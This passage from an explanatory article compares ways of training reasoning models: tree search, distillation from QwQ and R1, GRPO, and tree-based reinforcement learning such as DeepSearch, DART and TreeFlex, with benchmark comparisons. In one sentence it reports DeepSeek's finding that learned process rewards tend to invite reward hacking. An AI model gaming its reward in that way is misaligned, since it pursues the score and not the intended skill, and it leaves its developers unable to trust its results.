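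A second round avoids GPT-4o's fees by having the newly trained verifier write checks for another set of solutions. The program again discards the checks that reach the wrong verdict, and the verifier trains further on the rest. This is rejection sampling applied to checks, and the paper does not mention a tree search at this stage.

### What the verifier adds to voting

The table shows accuracy on MathVista with 12 answers per question. MM-Reasoner is the model that Sun and colleagues trained to write solutions.

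| Model that wrote the answers | Majority voting | Verifier after one round | Final verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.9% | 63.7% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 51.3% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| MM-Reasoner | 64.8% | 64.3% | 65.2% |

The final verifier beats voting by 1.2 points for Qwen2-VL-7B (12 of the benchmark's 1,000 questions) and by 0.4 points for MM-Reasoner. The gain for Llama is 4.6 points, perhaps because the verifier started from a stronger model than Llama.

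The training clearly improved Qwen2-VL-7B as a judge. Before training, having the model judge its own 12 answers gave 54.4%, far below voting, so most of the 9.7-point improvement only made up that shortfall.

Verification also takes compute, because the verifier writes a check for every answer. If a check is about as long as a solution, verifying four answers takes about as much compute as voting over eight. In that comparison, voting scores higher for Qwen2-VL-7B (61.1% to 59.8%) and MM-Reasoner (62.2% to 61.5%), and the verifier scores higher only for Llama (50.4% to 48.3%).

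In the paper's headline result, MM-Reasoner and the verifier together score 65.3% with 12 answers, above the 63.8% listed for GPT-4o. The category scores for this result match those of the run with eight answers, so the figure of 12 is probably a mistake. GPT-4o also seems likely to have answered only once, which would make the comparison uneven. A vote over MM-Reasoner's 12 answers, without the verifier, is enough to beat GPT-4o's score.

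No experiment replaces the searched solutions with directly sampled ones, so it is unknown how much search contributed to these results. A suitable test would directly sample the same number of solutions to the same questions, check them with GPT-4o, and train a second verifier on them. The direct samples might even work better, since the verifier is also applied to direct samples at test time. But a tree contains pairs of solutions that share a correct beginning and then differ by one mistake, and training on such pairs could make a verifier better at detecting individual mistakes.

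### Solutions distilled from QwQ

For MM-Reasoner, Sun and colleagues used distillation, in which a model trains on text written by a stronger one. They explain that tree search took too much computation to produce long solutions in large numbers. The stronger model was QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length but cannot take images as input.

Sun and colleagues used MAVIS-Geometry, a dataset of diagrams with matching text descriptions. They gave QwQ the description in place of the diagram, along with the question, and prompted it to explore, reflect and revisit earlier steps before writing out a clean solution. After dropping wrong answers, they paired QwQ's text with the original diagrams and fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 32,146 examples.

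With voting over 12 answers, this raised accuracy on MathVista from 62.9% to 64.8%. On MathVerse, another benchmark of problems with diagrams, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 25.9%. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points on MathVista's geometry questions and by 2.8 on its questions about charts and other figures, so the benefit extended beyond the subject of the training data. Results improved steadily as the dataset grew from 6,952 examples to its full size.

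The method works only if the description and the picture contain the same information. If a description gives an angle as 40° but the diagram doesn't label it, QwQ's solution will use the number. The student then learns to state a measurement that it can't read from the diagram, which is a form of hallucination.

### Distillation and search compared

Distillation takes much less compute for long solutions. Suppose QwQ writes 4,000 tokens per solution. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so this takes as much compute as generating about 18,000 tokens with a seven-billion-parameter model. In the earlier example, a search with *k* = 3 and *l* = 4 generated 45,000 tokens to build one path of 715 tokens. With steps of the same size, a path of about 4,000 tokens would take 1.5 million tokens, or roughly 80 times the compute of QwQ's solution.

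The comparison is less one-sided if the program keeps the rollouts, since they are also complete solutions. The comparison also doesn't count the training of the teacher, which somebody else has usually done.

Distillation can also improve a small model substantially. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, describes fine-tuning open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples from R1. The table compares one of these fine-tuned models with a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for over 10,000 steps, without distillation.

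| Model with 32 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |

The experiment doesn't include search, but a similar gap seems likely with it because search, like reinforcement learning, can only build on steps the small model can generate.

However, the teacher's ability limits how well its students perform. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, and none of its six students matched it. Questions the teacher never solves produce no training data, whereas a search can find and extend successes that its own model rarely reaches. The developer of the strongest model has no better teacher to copy, and DeepSeek concludes that going further may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

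A student model also learns its teacher's style, including its flaws. R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. A student trained on that text would probably do the same. Filtering by final answer doesn't remove these flaws, or bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Solutions found by search go through the same filter, but they are in the model's own style, which may make them easier for it to learn. In the Marco-o1 v2 study, for example, small models lost accuracy after training on QwQ's solutions.

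### Why DeepSeek gave up tree search

DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search early in R1's development and abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes DeepSeek's two reasons. First, text has an exponentially larger search space than chess. DeepSeek limited the number of extensions per node to keep the search manageable, but this could trap the model in a local optimum, a branch that looks better than its neighbors although a much better one exists elsewhere. Second, the search relied on a fine-grained value model, which was hard to train, and without a good one the model could not keep improving through repeated rounds of search.

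A search like MM-Verify's avoids the difficulty with the value model because it gets its rewards from rollouts and an answer key. It is still subject to the limit on extensions, since a search with a fixed *k* can miss every sound step.

DeepSeek also gave up on process reward models. It found that steps in general reasoning are hard to define, that automatic labels for them may be poor, and that a learned reward tends to cause reward hacking. Rollouts avoid the learned reward, but they still require dividing a solution into steps, and the labels they produce often differ from human labels. DeepSeek cautions that its failures do not prove these methods unworkable and suggests that tree search could complement R1's long reasoning at test time.

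### Reinforcement learning without a tree

DeepSeek instead used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of complete solutions to each question and rewards those with the right answer. A solution's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is its reward and the mean and standard deviation cover the group. If 4 of 16 solutions are right and the reward is 1 or 0, each right solution gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

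Reinforcement learning without tree search raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew much longer, and it began to reconsider its steps and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of backtracking. Tree search is therefore not necessary for teaching a model to reason at length.

The process still required a lot of computation. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 solutions per step, or about 5.3 million solutions, each up to tens of thousands of tokens long. It also depended on a capable base model. In DeepSeek's early trials, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters repeated themselves as their answers grew longer and made no meaningful progress on AIME. But a later run with Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

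### Where open models get their long reasoning

To make R1 more readable than R1-Zero, DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning examples in a natural, conversational style, fine-tuned the base model on them, and applied reinforcement learning. It then built a larger dataset by rejection sampling, fine-tuned again, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The long solutions in the larger dataset came from direct sampling, which works well once a model reasons at length.

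Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees*, write that reasoning models are usually trained in much the same way, citing R1 and the open Qwen3 family. Developers fine-tune a model on curated long chains of thought, then reward it for correct final answers. Smaller models can skip most of this by training on a larger model's solutions, as the models distilled from R1 did.

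Some researchers still use tree search to make multimodal training data. In *Reasoning Matters*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026) wanted reasoning that stays faithful to the picture, which can't be checked with an answer key. They ran up to 30 search iterations per question, with at most three children per node. Another model, Qwen3-VL, scored each finished rollout for agreement with the picture, sound logic and a correct answer. The best-scoring solution became the preferred example for a form of DPO. To make the rejected example, they sampled a solution directly and used a program to delete the words most closely tied to the picture.

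Training on 5,000 questions reduced the share of picture captions that mentioned nonexistent objects from 36.7% to 21.7% for one model and from 31.7% to 24.3% for another. Removing the search made hallucination more common, but removing the new training objective did more harm. Kong and colleagues relied on scores from a judge, Qwen3-VL, so their success also depends on how well it can detect a misread picture.

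### Tree search during reinforcement learning

GRPO gives every token in a solution the same advantage, so a wrong turn in a correct solution gets as much credit as the useful steps. A tree allows credit to be assigned more finely, because comparing solutions that share a prefix shows which continuations succeed. Several recent systems therefore build trees during reinforcement learning and use the trees' values to train the model directly, instead of using them to select solutions for a fixed dataset.

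*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had nearly stopped improving after 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The program usually searched only questions on which all four attempts had failed. When it found a correct solution, it stored the solution for later training to avoid repeating the search.

The search extends branches until they reach an answer or a depth limit, then scores a correct answer as +1 and anything else as −1. If an iteration finds no correct answer, the program backs up the score of the wrong solution in which the model was most confident. Wu and colleagues expected confident mistakes to reveal systematic errors. Choosing a wrong solution at random instead lowered the final model's average accuracy from 62.95% to 62.09%.

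The value of step *i* in a solution with *l* steps is *i*/*l* of the result, with a minimum share of 0.1, and a failure cannot lower a value that is already positive. The first step of a five-step solution therefore has a value of 0.2 after one success and keeps it even if the next nine attempts fail, whereas its soft estimate would fall from 1 to 0.1. During training, each step's advantage is calculated by passing its value through a function that limits extreme values, then subtracting the average result for the whole tree.

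The table compares DeepSearch with continuing ordinary reinforcement learning from the same model. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training | Extra steps | GPU-hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| Ordinary | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

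For about the same compute, DeepSearch gained 1.25 points and ordinary training gained 0.08. This is good evidence that search can help when ordinary training has stalled, although the gain is small. The paper's claim of a 72-fold improvement in efficiency is misleading because it compares DeepSearch's 330 GPU-hours with the 24,000 used to train the starting model, which DeepSearch also needed.

The first version of DeepSearch added a tree but averaged 60.27%, below the model it started from. A new rule for passing results back up the tree raised this to 61.38%, and giving each step its own advantage raised it to 61.85%. Wu and colleagues apparently compared these versions on the same benchmarks they used for the final result, so part of the final lead may come from picking the version that happened to score best.

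They also chose which node to expand by comparing all the unexpanded nodes in the tree, based mainly on their parents' values, instead of descending from the root with UCT. This added another 0.6 points to the trained model's accuracy. On very hard problems, it reduced the average search from 210 iterations to 189, but each tree still took about 18 minutes.

### Trees for tools and agents

DART, Li and colleagues' system for tool use, teaches reasoning models to run Python code in the middle of a long chain of thought. It starts with two ordinary solutions per question. It then looks for points just after a clause where the model is very uncertain about the next word, inserts a short hint that opens a code block, and has the model continue in two ways. Three rounds of this bring the total to eight solutions.

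A node's value is the share of finished solutions below it that are correct, as in a soft estimate. If *r* is the value of a node, its advantage is

$$A = (r - r_{\text{root}}) + (r - r_{\text{parent}})$$

Suppose four of the eight solutions are correct, so the root has a value of 0.5. After one prefix, both continuations that use code succeed and the original, which doesn't use code, fails, so the prefix has a value of 2/3. Each continuation with code gets an advantage of 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83, and the original gets −0.5 − 0.67 = −1.17. The model learns to use code there without a separate reward for using it.

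On AIME 2024, DART raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 52.2% to 73.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning without tools reached 69.2%. Using the same trees but assigning one advantage to each whole solution gave 70.6%, which suggests that the step-level values helped. Branching at random points gave only 66.8%. But with Qwen3-8B, a rival method that rewards early use of code scored slightly higher than DART on AIME 2024 and 3.5 points higher on AIME 2025.

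The same study found that fine-tuning on a fixed dataset can reduce a model's accuracy. START, an earlier method, also inserts hints about tools, but it keeps the correct solutions and fine-tunes the model on them. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 52.2% to 44.3% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 64.2% to 35.8% for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models used code rigidly, in ways that barely helped the solution or led it in the wrong direction. They attribute the decline to fine-tuning on a small amount of unfamiliar data. Solutions from a tree search could do similar damage to a model that already reasons well.

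Using trees inside reinforcement learning also introduces biases. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Its program looks for a branch whose text was unusually improbable under the model, returns to its parent, and samples new siblings. The old branch and its new siblings are not directly comparable, because the program selected the old branch for its text but did not select the siblings that way. In early training, the selected branches had advantages 0.076 lower on average than those of their new siblings, while two new siblings differed by almost nothing.

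Improbable text tended to go with failure, so this bias lowers the chosen branch's estimated value, whereas choosing the highest reward raises it. Fu and colleagues estimate how strongly improbability and failure are linked and correct the value accordingly. If the expected result falls by 0.04 for each standard deviation of improbability, the correction adds roughly 0.075 to the value of the most improbable of 20 branches, which is about 1.87 standard deviations more improbable than average. Together with two changes to how the tree grows, this correction raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 1.5 points over an earlier tree-based method, across three models and two types of question.

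Other agents choose their own branches. In *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a short summary of each saved state, reads all the summaries, and decides where to continue and what to do there. The search uses no node values and no UCT rule. Reinforcement learning rewards the search as a whole for its final result, but a turn with an invalid tool call gets no credit even if the search succeeds.

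This approach again relies on the model's judgement of its own work, but training can now improve that judgement. After such training, a four-billion-parameter model correctly answered 48.8% of a set of difficult research questions, while an agent that kept its whole history in one text answered 41.5%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, a nine-billion-parameter version solved 54.9% of the tasks, while a system that hands parts of its work to separate branches solved 43.3%. The software comparison is less exact because the two systems trained on different selections of tasks. TreeFlex still uses its tree at test time, whereas DART's models write a single solution.
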